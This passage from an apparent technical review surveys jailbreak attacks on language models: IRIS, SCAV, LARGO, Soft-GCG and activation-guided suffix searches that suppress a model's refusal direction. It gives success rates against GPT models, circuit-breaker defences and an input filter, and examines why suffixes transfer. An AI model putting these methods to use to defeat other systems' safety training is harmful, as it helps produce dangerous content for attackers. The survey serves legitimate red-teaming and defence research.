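Another version of IRIS suggests that an attack can be weaker on the source model and still transfer better. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and penalised the features associated with harmful requests. With this penalty added to the refusal penalty, the attack succeeded on 30% of requests to Llama 3, the source, and 32% to Llama 2, the best-defended target. Without the autoencoder penalty, it succeeded on 50% and 8%. Huang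 and colleagues set the autoencoder versions aside as weaker, which was true on Llama 3 but not on Llama 2.

The refusal directions of Llama 3 and Vicuna almost certainly point different ways in each model's own coordinates, so it isn't obvious why text that suppresses Llama 3's should affect Vicuna. The hypothesis must be that both models' refusals depend on similar features of the text, so text that hides those features from one model also hides them from the other. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the same suffixes lower the refusal component inside Vicuna and Mistral. Huang and colleagues report no such measurement, so the transfer rates support the hypothesis only indirectly.

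### One prompt against closed models

OpenAI released the closed models in these experiments between 2023 and early 2025 and has since replaced them. The results are still useful for comparing the methods, because each was tested on the same targets.

In the main test, Huang and colleagues took each method's best suffix or prompt out of 50 and used it on 50 new AdvBench requests. The table includes two open models with circuit-breaker training, a defence that disrupts a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful content. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

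| Target | GCG | IRIS with GCG | AutoDAN | IRIS with AutoDAN | SCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% | 70% |
| o3-mini | – | – | 28% | 66% | 40% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | – | 74% | 34% | 46% | 10% |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | – | 90% | 70% | 56% | 66% |

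IRIS with AutoDAN also succeeded on 54% of requests to o1-mini, 48% of those to o1-preview and 90% of those to DeepSeek's reasoning model. Reasoning before answering did not reliably protect these models, since the attack succeeded less often, on 80% of requests, against DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

The o1-mini result also depends on a filter that OpenAI placed in front of the model, which rejected some prompts before the model saw them. Of the 2,500 combinations of prompt and request, the filter stopped 41%, the model refused 38% and 22% succeeded. The best prompt got past the filter on 48 of 50 requests. Much of its advantage over the average prompt may therefore have come from avoiding the filter, which the refusal penalty was not designed to do.

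On the 200 requests of HarmBench, the same prompts succeeded less often against most of the models. The success rate, as judged by HarmBench's own classifier, was 56% on GPT-4o, 73% on GPT-4o-mini, 26% on GPT-4 and 43% on o1-mini. With Llama Guard 2 judging the same replies, the rates were 44%, 58%, 32% and 36%, so the choice of judge changes the success rate by up to 15 points.

### What the objective, the optimiser and the choice of prompt each contribute

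Suppressing the refusal direction accounts for only part of the 76% success rate on GPT-4o. The IRIS objective raised success by 20 points with either optimiser, from 2% to 22% with GCG and from 56% to 76% with AutoDAN. Changing the optimiser had a much larger effect, as replacing GCG with AutoDAN under the ordinary objective raised success from 2% to 56%.

The relative gains from changing the objective and changing the optimiser were different on other models. On GPT-4, the IRIS objective added 30 points to GCG and 38 to AutoDAN, while switching from GCG to AutoDAN added only 14 with the ordinary objective and 22 with IRIS. On GPT-3.5, either change alone brought the rate above 70%, and making both added little more. With 50 requests per test, any single rate could easily be off by ten points or more, but the IRIS objective had the higher rate in all eight comparisons on the four GPT models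 in the table.

Switching to AutoDAN changes the optimiser and also brings in a template that a person wrote to make models comply. The template's wording may account for much of the transfer, but the comparison doesn't include the unoptimised template, so its effect can't be separated from that of the genetic search. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that only the GCG version of IRIS, which reached 22% on GPT-4o, is fully automatic. The new objective also combines two changes, the penalty and the new response, which they tested separately only on Llama 3.

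Choosing the best prompt is also a major cause. The table shows each method's results on GPT-4o when the attacker uses each prompt on its own request, uses the best prompt on every new request, or tries all 50 prompts on each new request.

| Method | Prompt made for the request | Best single prompt | Any of 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 56% | 70% |
| SCAV | 6% | 60% | 92% |
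| IRIS with AutoDAN | 54% | 76% | 86% |

Choosing one good AutoDAN prompt raised AutoDAN from 2% to 56%, about as much as adding the IRIS objective to all of the prompts, which raised it to 54%. The first column gives the clearest evidence for the objective because it involves no selection. IRIS seems to produce good prompts often, whereas AutoDAN produces a few among many failures.

Selection can also work without activations. The best plain GCG suffix from one Mistral model succeeded on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5, slightly more than IRIS. But the best plain suffix from any of the five source models succeeded on only 6% of requests to GPT-4o and 2% to GPT-4.

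The paper is unclear about how the attacker chooses the suffix. Its first definition of the best suffix uses results on the target model, which would take 2,500 queries to the target and weaken the claim that the attack needs few queries. If Huang and colleagues instead chose the suffix by its results on Llama 3, the attacker would need no queries to the target before the attack itself.

### SCAV with one prompt and with fifty

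When the attacker may try all 50 prompts, SCAV succeeds on slightly more requests than IRIS against GPT-4o (92% and 86%), GPT-3.5 (100% and 96%), GPT-4o-mini (92% and 90%) and o3-mini (80% and 78%). The differences are only one to three requests out of 50, so the two methods are best treated as tied.

With a single prompt, IRIS usually succeeded more often than SCAV, most clearly on o3-mini, where IRIS succeeded on 66% of requests and SCAV on 40%. The two results are consistent if SCAV's prompts each work on a different set of requests while the IRIS prompts overlap more. An attacker with one attempt would prefer IRIS, but one with many attempts could use either. The 50-prompt rate is more relevant to a company that wants to know how vulnerable its model is, because a real attacker can try more than once.

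GPT-4 is an exception to the pattern, with a success rate of 54% for SCAV's best prompt and 52% for the best IRIS prompt. It is therefore puzzling that one of the paper's statistical tests reports a significant advantage for IRIS over SCAV on GPT-4 after the best prompts have been chosen.

### Circuit breakers and the borrowed baselines

The results on circuit-breaker models differ from those on GPT. IRIS worked better with GCG than with AutoDAN on both models, with success rates of 74% versus 46% on Llama 3 and 90% versus 56% on Mistral. On the Mistral model, using the IRIS objective lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 56%.

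The defended Llama 3 is also an unusually easy test of transfer, because its developers made it by further training the source model. Huang and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction computed on ordinary Llama 3 made the defended version comply with 94% of requests. The two models evidently still share the direction, or something close to it, as Gupta and colleagues' results on fine-tuned copies suggest, so a suffix that suppresses it in one has a good chance of suppressing it in the other. This reasoning doesn't apply to the defended Mistral or GPT-4o.

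The paper's abstract compares IRIS's 25% success rate on HarmBench requests against the defended Llama 3 with 2.5% for GCG. GCG had the advantage of running directly on the defended model. But Huang and colleagues took the 2.5% from the 2024 paper that introduced circuit breakers, along with 8.7% for an attack that changes activations and 9.6% for one that optimises input vectors. They did not rerun any of these attacks, so differences in system prompts or other settings could account for some of the gap.

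Their own experiments suggest a smaller advantage. On AdvBench, with each suffix or prompt used on the request it was made for, plain GCG suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded on 18% of requests to the defended model, AutoDAN on 16%, and IRIS with AutoDAN on 28%. IRIS was therefore ahead by less than a factor of two when the same team ran every method under the same conditions. These tests used different requests and a different judge from the HarmBench comparison, so they don't show that the 2.5% is wrong.

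### Tests since 2025

The newest evidence comes from open models and is mixed. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) added a vector to a small model's activations to steer it away from refusal, then used GCG's search to find a suffix that reproduced the resulting activations. One suffix optimised over about 20 requests worked on 30–60% of new requests on its source model, according to the HarmBench classifier. On other models from the same developer's family, it worked on 0–40% of requests, and on at most 10% in seven of ten tests. Akar's main models gave harmful replies to 5–14% of requests without a suffix, so the suffix may have had no effect in most of these transfer tests.

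The search method alone doesn't explain the jailbreak suffixes' low success rate. When Akar used it to make models answer in German, a suffix from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model worked 95% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter version, compared with 5–10% for the jailbreak suffixes on the same pair. Refusal may be harder to steer. Adding the anti-refusal vector directly to Gemma-2-2B produced harmful answers to only half the requests, which limits what a suffix imitating that vector can do. The attack also lacks IRIS's likelihood term, and the tests are small, so they are not a replication of IRIS.

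*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) is closer to SCAV. It scores AutoDAN's candidates with a classifier that predicts refusal from the activations in a middle layer, which saves time because the source model doesn't have to run to the end. Prompts from two Qwen models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, often transferred at least as well as plain AutoDAN's. Middle layers gave better transfer than the earliest or latest ones.

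A penalty on refusal can also hurt transfer. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained a model to carry out multi-turn jailbreaks and added a penalty for provoking refusals. The penalty raised success on the model used in training but lowered it on others, apparently because the attacker learnt to make aggressive requests earlier. The setting differs enough from suffix search that the result is more a warning about such penalties than a test of IRIS.

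A limited search of work published up to December 2026 found no test of IRIS, SCAV or a similar activation-based objective against the leading closed models of 2026, so how well these methods work on those models is unknown.

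## Activation-guided suffixes and LARGO: from activations back to text

IRIS searches for tokens directly, which is slow. Optimising vectors is much easier, since the attacker can follow the gradient and adjust every number in a soft prompt slightly at each step. But a closed model accepts only text, so the attacker must eventually turn the vectors into tokens, and they can lose much of their effect. Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, try to preserve the effect by having the model put the vectors into words. Cakar and colleagues instead move gradually from vectors to tokens during the search, a method they call Soft-GCG. They also tested Activation-Guided GCG, which searches over tokens as IRIS does but scores them only by the refusal direction.

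### What rounding loses

The simplest way to convert optimised vectors back to text is to replace each one with the nearest token in the vocabulary. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) defines the nearest token as the one whose vector has the highest dot product with the optimised vector. According to *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), earlier research found that nearest-token replacement "strongly degrades performance".

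Akar optimised soft suffixes to make a model answer in German. They worked on 97% of prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 93% for Qwen3-1.7B, but after Akar rounded the vectors to tokens, none of the replies were in German. A token-by-token search with the same objective reached 53% on Gemma and 80% on Qwen, so suitable tokens existed that rounding did not find.

One likely reason is that the optimiser can put a vector anywhere in a space of thousands of dimensions, while the vocabulary offers only tens or hundreds of thousands of points, so the nearest token may be far away. Rounding also treats each position separately, although the optimiser adjusted the vectors to work together. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, represented by the numbers 0 and 1, and an attack works best when the numbers at two positions add up to 0.8. An optimiser might produce 0.4 and 0.4. Rounding gives 0 and 0, which misses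 the target by 0.8, while 0 and 1 would miss it by 0.2.

Some methods round to tokens after every step instead of once at the end. They can stall because rounding undoes any update too small to reach a different token. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* proposes keeping the unrounded vectors between steps and using the rounded tokens only to compute the gradient, so small updates add up. Cakar and colleagues tried this for jailbreaks and found that it underperformed.

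### LARGO: having the model write the suffix

LARGO first optimises a soft prompt placed after the harmful request, using GCG's objective of making an affirmative opening more likely. Li and colleagues then give the optimised vectors to the same model as if they were a user's message and have it summarise the message. They append the summary to the original request and test the result. If the model still refuses, they convert the summary back into vectors and start another round from them.

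The "latent" vectors in the method's name are input vectors, not activations from deeper in the model, and LARGO does not use a refusal direction. The summaries are fluent paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as a software update or a late delivery. Because such text might not preserve any of the vectors' effect, Li and colleagues also had the models summarise random vectors. Suffixes made from random vectors succeeded on 2.0% of requests to Llama-2-7B, 2.5% to Llama-2-13B and 5.5% to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. With optimised vectors, the rates were 42%, 51% and 79%.

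Some of this gap may come from repeated attempts. LARGO gets up to 15 rounds per request and stops at the first success, and the paper doesn't report whether the random vectors got as many. If each random summary had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one of 15 would work about 26% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure, but a fair control still needs the same number of attempts.

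The main experiments used 200 AdvBench requests. A reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase and included keywords the researchers had picked from the request. They also rescored the Llama-2-7B replies with GPT-4 and the StrongREJECT rubric. The baselines included AdvPrompter, which trains a separate language model to write suffixes.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Phi-3 | Llama-2-7B, StrongREJECT |
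|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39.0% | 20.0% | 54.5% | 25.5% |
| AutoDAN | 18.0% | 7.0% | 76.0% | 12.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| LARGO | 42.0% | 51.0% | 79.0% | 28.0% |

The abstract's claim that LARGO beats AutoDAN by 44 points is for Llama-2-13B, where the gap was largest. On Llama-2-7B, LARGO's lead over GCG under StrongREJECT is 2.5 points, or five requests out of 200, which could easily be chance. A useless reply can also easily satisfy the keyword rule. In one of the paper's examples of a successful jailbreak, the model begins its advice on a robbery by recommending patience, apparently because the suffix included thanks for the reader's patience with a delivery.

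GCG may have done worse here than it could have. Li and colleagues gave every method the same suffix length and number of search iterations, but one LARGO iteration contains a whole run of gradient descent, while one GCG iteration changes a single token. When they optimised one suffix for many requests, GCG succeeded on 9.5% of new requests to Llama-2-7B and LARGO on 22.0%. Zou and colleagues had reached 84% with GCG on the same model. Their additional training requests and more lenient judge probably don't explain a gap this large.

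LARGO's suffixes are more fluent than GCG's, so a filter that rejects gibberish would be much less likely to catch them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and on Llama-2-7B it averaged 65 for LARGO's suffixes and 3,250 for GCG's. LARGO's successful searches took an average of 6.4 rounds of about 25 seconds each, or a little under three minutes.

### How well LARGO's suffixes transfer

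Li and colleagues tried each successful suffix on the other models, including Qwen2.5-14B, which they had not used as a source. The table gives LARGO's success rate, with GCG's in brackets.

| Source | To Llama-2-7B | To Llama-2-13B | To Phi-3 | To Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | – | 13.1% (5.1%) | 19.0% (1.3%) | 13.1% (3.8%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 31.4% (12.5%) | – | 23.5% (7.5%) | 8.8% (12.5%) |
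| Phi-3 | 12.0% (0.9%) | 7.6% (0.9%) | – | 13.3% (2.8%) |

These rates count only the requests on which the attack had succeeded on the source model. The highest, 31.4%, is 32 of the 102 suffixes that had worked on Llama-2-13B. Those 32 are 16% of all 200 requests, compared with 2.5% for GCG. LARGO also had more successes than GCG from Llama-2-13B to Qwen, 9 compared with 5, although this is the one case in which GCG has the higher rate.

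LARGO therefore transferred better than this version of GCG, but most of its suffixes failed on each new model. Li and colleagues do not report how often the target models answered the same requests without a suffix, so the suffixes may not have caused all the successes. They also tested no closed models, although being able to attack one is the main reason to convert vectors to text.

The LARGO paper suggests that its suffixes transfer better because they express higher-level meaning that different models share. It doesn't test this explanation, and Akar's results only partly support it. Akar had a larger model rewrite an optimised suffix as readable text halfway through the search. This greatly improved transfer for suffixes meant to make a model answer in German. A suffix from Gemma-2-2B worked on 5% of prompts to Gemma-2-9B without the rewriting and on 100% with it, though the two tests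 used different prompts. For suffixes meant to stop refusals, transfer between these models was at most 10% with or without the rewriting. A plausible explanation is that readable text can simply ask for an answer in German, which any capable model will understand, whereas asking a model not to refuse seldom works.

### Scoring a suffix only by the refusal direction

Activation-Guided GCG keeps GCG's token search and discards the affirmative opening. Let *c*(ℓ, *p*) be the component of the activation at layer ℓ and token position *p* along the refusal direction. Cakar and colleagues took the direction published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which comes from layer 14 and the last position of the prompt, and compared five objectives to minimise:

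- Single: *c*(14, last)², at one layer and one position
- Negative: *c*(14, last), the same component without squaring
- Layer: the average of *c*(14, *p*)² over all positions
- Token: the average of *c*(ℓ, last)² over all layers
- All: the average of *c*(ℓ, *p*)² over all layers and positions

As in IRIS, squaring makes zero the best possible value. The Negative objective has no such floor, so it rewards a suffix for pushing the component as far below zero as possible. Two of the objectives cover all positions, but the suffix can't change the activations for the request before it, because a token can affect only its own position and later ones.

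For each objective, the researchers optimised one suffix for 200 steps over many AdvBench requests and tested it on new requests. They scored the replies with refusal-phrase matching, the Llama Guard safety classifier and the HarmBench classifier.

| Method | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
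| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The All objective looks almost as good as ablation by phrase matching, but the HarmBench classifier judged its answers harmful for only 1 request in 100, compared with 62 for ablation. With no attack (first row), 39% of replies contained none of the listed phrases, although neither classifier judged any of them harmful. The model was presumably refusing in words that weren't on the list, which would explain part of the discrepancy.

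Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than targeting a single site, and that refusal is therefore spread across the model's layers and positions. The evidence is weak. All beats Single by 7 points under phrase matching and 3 under Llama Guard, but Single beats All by 3 under HarmBench. Each result comes from only one suffix, and different GCG runs can produce very different suffixes. They acknowledge that a broader objective might do better simply because it gives the optimiser more information.

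### Why suppressing refusal did not produce answers

Llama 2 answered many of these requests after ablation, so it was capable of answering them, and the suffixes must have done less than ablation did. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues had found that adding a successful jailbreak suffix to 128 harmful requests lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction almost to the level of harmless requests, whereas random suffixes left it high. But that experiment started with a suffix that worked, so it doesn't show that any suffix that lowers the similarity will work.

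A suffix optimized to lower the refusal component might still not get the model to answer the request, for several possible reasons. Ablation removes the component at every token of the reply, while these objectives measure it only in the prompt, so the model could still start refusing as it writes. Two hundred steps may also have been too few to lower the component very far, and Cakar and colleagues don't report how far it fell. The suffix could also lower the component by changing the subject, since the objective doesn't reward answering the original request. IRIS, by contrast, also makes a chosen response more likely.

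The third problem appears in an earlier method, Subspace Rerouting. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations, then searched for suffixes that moved a harmful request's activations to the harmless side. They report success rates of 80–95% on several small models, often within minutes. But they note that many suffixes led models to start discussing bombs and then write Python classes named "Bomb", which they attribute to training data dominated by hacking requests.

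Akar rescored Winninger and colleagues' published outputs with the HarmBench classifier and got much lower success rates. Akar also ran one version of Subspace Rerouting on Gemma-2-2B with 22 harmful requests. None of the replies contained a refusal phrase, but the HarmBench classifier counted only one as harmful.

| Attack on Gemma-2-2B | Phrase matching | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36.4% | 13.6% |
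| Subspace Rerouting, steering version | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Akar's suffixes | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| Adding the anti-refusal vector directly | 81.8% | 50.0% |

Akar's suffixes, which imitate the vector's effect on activations, avoided refusal phrases slightly more often than the vector but led to harmful answers only about half as often. With so few requests, small differences mean little, but the pattern matches the one on Llama 2. Text can prevent stock refusals as an intervention on activations does, without reproducing the effect that yields an answer.

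### From a non-refusal to a useful answer

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how poorly non-refusal works as a proxy for harm. Five people rated how fully 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts gave the attacker what they wanted, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overestimated the human score by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier was off by only 0.01.

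Phrase matching was no better at ranking attacks. On GPT-3.5, its ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The attack that ranks first under phrase matching may therefore not be the best one, which is a particular problem when comparing All with Single.

Souly and colleagues argue that a model gives a harmful answer only if it both complies with the request and is capable of answering it, and that jailbreaks often make it less capable. To test capability separately, they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, which complies with harmful requests even without a jailbreak because its developers had removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores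 on harmless multiple-choice questions.

It is hard to check whether a dangerous answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters not to answer school mathematics questions, for example, then used jailbreaks to make it answer. They define the jailbreak tax as

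tax = (*B* − *J*)/*B*

where *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. Questions it still refuses don't count towards *J*, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak works.

The original model solved 93.9% of the problems. With PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, the tax was 91%, so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct. Simply countermanding the instruction not to answer had no tax, which shows that the model had kept its ability. How often an attack got an answer didn't predict its tax. The tax also appeared with the safety training of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. PAIR and a related attack got it to answer over 99% of mathematics problems reworded to sound dangerous, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

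Nikolić and colleagues did not test Activation-Guided GCG or LARGO, so the jailbreak tax for these methods is unknown. The tax also matters less for Activation-Guided GCG on Llama 2, because almost none of the replies counted as successful jailbreaks under the HarmBench classifier.

### Soft-GCG: from mixtures to tokens

Soft-GCG returns to GCG's original objective, the affirmative opening, and tries to reach it faster. At each position of the suffix, it keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary instead of choosing one token. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and gives the model the weighted average of the token vectors:

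*w* = softmax((*φ* + *g*)/*τ*), *e* = Σᵥ *w*ᵥ*E*ᵥ

Here *φ* is the list of scores, *E*ᵥ is the vector for token *v*, and *g* is random noise that helps the search avoid settling too early. The temperature *τ* controls how evenly the weights are spread. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and no noise, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.2, the first token gets over 99%.

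The search starts at a high temperature, where it can blend tokens freely and follow the gradient. The temperature then falls until the average at each position is almost identical to a single token's vector. Replacing each average with the highest-scoring token should therefore change the prompt little, whereas an ordinary soft prompt may end up far from any token.

On the same hardware, a Soft-GCG run took about 2.5 minutes and a standard GCG run took 81 minutes. Soft-GCG also had a higher success rate on Llama 2, but only under phrase matching. In the same paper, phrase matching gave GCG a score of 76% when HarmBench found no harmful answers. So it's unclear whether Soft-GCG finds working jailbreaks faster or only finds suffixes that avoid stock refusals.

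Cakar and colleagues also ran Soft-GCG on four sizes of Gemma 3, again measuring success by phrase matching. The success rate was 100% with 270 million parameters, 58% with 1 billion, 34% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. The smallest model's replies had become incoherent, so its 100% doesn't show that the jailbreaks worked. Phrase matching usually overstates success, so the attack almost certainly failed on the 12-billion-parameter model.

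They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but this experiment can't test that idea because Soft-GCG doesn't use the refusal direction. They also mention that Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder. All four models share that vocabulary, so it can't by itself explain the decline with size. The larger models may have better safety training, or they may need a longer search.

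A longer search might help Activation-Guided GCG too. When Akar doubled the steps from 250 to 500 for a similar attack, the success rate under HarmBench rose from 27% to 32% on Gemma-2-2B and from 41% to 55% on Qwen3-1.7B. Cakar and colleagues' GCG baseline on Llama 2 also looks unusually weak by their strict measure, which put its success rate at 0%. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and got 18% under their graded judge. Their rate under phrase matching, a more lenient measure, was 34%, compared with 76% by Cakar and colleagues' lenient measure.

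Cakar and colleagues tested the activation objectives only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and they tested each suffix only on the model they had optimised it for. Their experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether suffixes that target the refusal direction, or those from Soft-GCG, transfer between models.

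## What distinguishes suffixes that transfer: a study of 10,000 per model

IRIS and Activation-Guided GCG both assume that a suffix works better if it suppresses refusal inside the model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, using ordinary GCG suffixes. They made 10,000 for each of four open models, tried them on new requests, and measured how the successful ones changed the model's activations. The 2026 paper revises a version from October 2025. It has a hundred times as many suffixes for two of the models and uses a different regression, and some of its results differ.

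The study uses "transfer" in two senses. Intra-model transfer, a form of universality, means that a suffix optimised for one request also works on another request to the same model. Inter-model transfer means that the suffix also works on another model. Nearly all the evidence concerns intra-model transfer.

### The suffixes and the judge

Ball and colleagues ran GCG on four models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each model, they used 100 random seeds for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, which produced 10,000 suffixes. Pairing each suffix with the 99 requests other than its own gives 990,000 pairs per model.

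A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the replies. To check it, a research assistant reviewed 2,000 replies, 500 from each model, and agreed with the judge on all but 27 (98.65% agreement). The researchers deliberately included 557 apparent successes because a random sample would have contained very few from the better-defended models. This is a much better check than most jailbreak papers provide, but even a low error rate matters when only 1 or 2% of attempts succeed.

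Some requests were much easier to jailbreak than others, and some suffixes worked on many more requests than others. Sometimes a suffix failed on the request it was optimized for but worked on others, as in the IRIS experiments.

### Four possible predictors

Ball and colleagues measured four quantities that might predict whether a suffix works on a new request.

**Semantic similarity** compares the new request with the one used to optimise the suffix. If *E*(*p*) is a vector that represents the meaning of request *p*, the similarity of *p* and *p*′ is the cosine

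*E*(*p*)·*E*(*p*′) / (‖*E*(*p*)‖ ‖*E*(*p*′)‖)

The researchers took these vectors from the model's own activations and, separately, from a small model built to compare sentences.

The other three quantities use the refusal direction r̂. Let *a* be the activation at the end of a request with no suffix, and *a*′ the activation when the suffix follows the request.

**Refusal connectivity** is *a*·r̂, the request's component along the refusal direction before the attacker adds anything.

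**Suffix push** is the amount by which the suffix lowers that component:

push = *a*·r̂ − *a*′·r̂

**Orthogonal shift** is the distance the suffix moves the activation in all other directions:

shift = ‖(*a*′ − (*a*′·r̂)r̂) − (*a* − (*a*·r̂)r̂)‖

Each bracket is an activation after directional ablation, so the shift is the distance between the two activations once their refusal components are gone. (The paper uses a refusal direction that need not have length 1. This changes the scale of connectivity and push, but not the results below, because the researchers rescaled every quantity.)

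In the earlier two-dimensional example, r̂ was (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request had the activation (7, 6), whose component along r̂ was 9. Suppose three suffixes move this activation to different places.

| Suffix | New activation | New refusal component | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B | (3, 9) | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| C | (0, 5) | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Suffix A only removes part of the refusal component, which ablation would remove entirely. Suffix B changes the activation just as much but leaves the refusal component unchanged. Suffix C makes both kinds of change. In two dimensions, the orthogonal shift can only happen along one line. A real activation has thousands of other directions, and the measure records only the total distance, so two suffixes with the same orthogonal shift may have moved the activation in completely different directions.

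Ball and colleagues used activations from only the layer where the refusal direction most affects the model's behaviour. This may miss part of a suffix's effect if refusal is spread across layers, as Cakar and colleagues argue.

### How the regression works

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of success changes with each quantity when the others stay the same. If *p* is the probability that a suffix works on a request, the model is

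log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁·connectivity + β₂·push + β₃·shift + interactions + baselines

The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The researchers rescaled each quantity so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. A coefficient of 1 therefore means raising a quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7. The interaction terms let the effect of one quantity depend on the value of another.

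The 990,000 pairs are not independent, because each suffix appears in 99 of them and each request in 9,900. If one request is unusually easy to jailbreak for some unmeasured reason, an ordinary regression would treat its thousands of successes as separate pieces of evidence. The mixed-effects regression accounts for this by giving each request, each suffix and each group of suffixes optimised for the same request its own baseline chance of success.

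### What predicted success on new requests

The table shows the coefficients for the four models. The last row comes from a second regression that added semantic similarity to the other three quantities.

| Quantity | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
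| Semantic similarity | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2. Their size is more informative, because with nearly a million pairs, even a small coefficient can easily be significant if the variable differs from pair to pair. The −0.05 for semantic similarity on Vicuna is an example.

*Suffix push* was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna. For an average request and suffix on Qwen, the regression gives a 2.9% chance of success. If the push is one standard deviation larger and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change nearly triples the chance, but only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

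*Refusal connectivity* ranked first on Vicuna. As expected, requests that started with a larger refusal component were harder to jailbreak. The size of the effect may be partly an artefact, because the total of 990,000 pairs matches a count that includes all 100 requests, and Vicuna answers some of them without any suffix. Those requests would count as successes for almost every suffix, and they probably have low refusal connectivity. With only 100 requests, the coefficient also rests on far less evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

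Push and connectivity need to be in the same regression. In the first version of the study, push by itself had almost no relationship with success on Vicuna, with a coefficient of −0.05. Adding connectivity and orthogonal shift raised the coefficient to 1.12. A likely reason is that requests with a large refusal component have more of it to remove. A push of 5 on a request that starts at 9 leaves a component of 4, while a smaller push of 3 on a request that starts at 5 leaves only 2.

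*Semantic similarity* added very little. On Qwen, the three other quantities accounted for 69% of the variation in success on the scale the regression uses, and adding similarity raised this by half a percentage point. The largest gain on any model was 1.6 points, on Llama 2. A suffix optimised for a question about hacking is therefore not much more likely to work on another question about hacking than on one about drugs. But all 100 requests were harmful questions, so the study doesn't show how much similarity would matter across a wider range of prompts.

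A larger *orthogonal shift* was associated with more success on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less on Vicuna and Llama 2. The direction also depended on the size of the push. On Qwen, the interaction between shift and push was −0.91, so the coefficient for shift falls from 0.29 at an average push to −0.62 at a push one standard deviation above average. On Llama 2, it rises from −0.28 to 0.12. Ball and colleagues warn against reading much into the signs of the interactions, and these reversals are a good reason to be just as careful with the main coefficient.

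The first version found a positive effect of orthogonal shift on all four models, but its claim that orthogonal shift generally predicts transfer doesn't hold up well in the newer regression. That isn't very surprising, because the measure adds together every change a suffix makes except the one along the refusal direction. The first version also had only one suffix per request for Vicuna and Llama 2, and its regression had no baselines for individual requests and suffixes. Either of these differences could explain why the results changed.

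The three measured quantities also explained only 19% of the variation on Llama 3.2, compared with 50 to 69% on the other models. Including the baselines raised the Llama 3.2 figure to 66%. Most of the explained variation on Llama 3.2 therefore comes from properties of particular requests and suffixes that none of the three quantities captures.

GCG's own loss can be a misleading predictor of transfer. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports that suffixes with a high final loss worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, more often than those with a low loss. On Mistral-7B, suffixes from searches of only ten steps worked on other requests 30% of the time. The paper suggests that a long search fits the suffix too closely to its original request. This is plausible, but Mistral-7B is weakly defended, and a short search may achieve much less on Llama 2.

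### One pair of models

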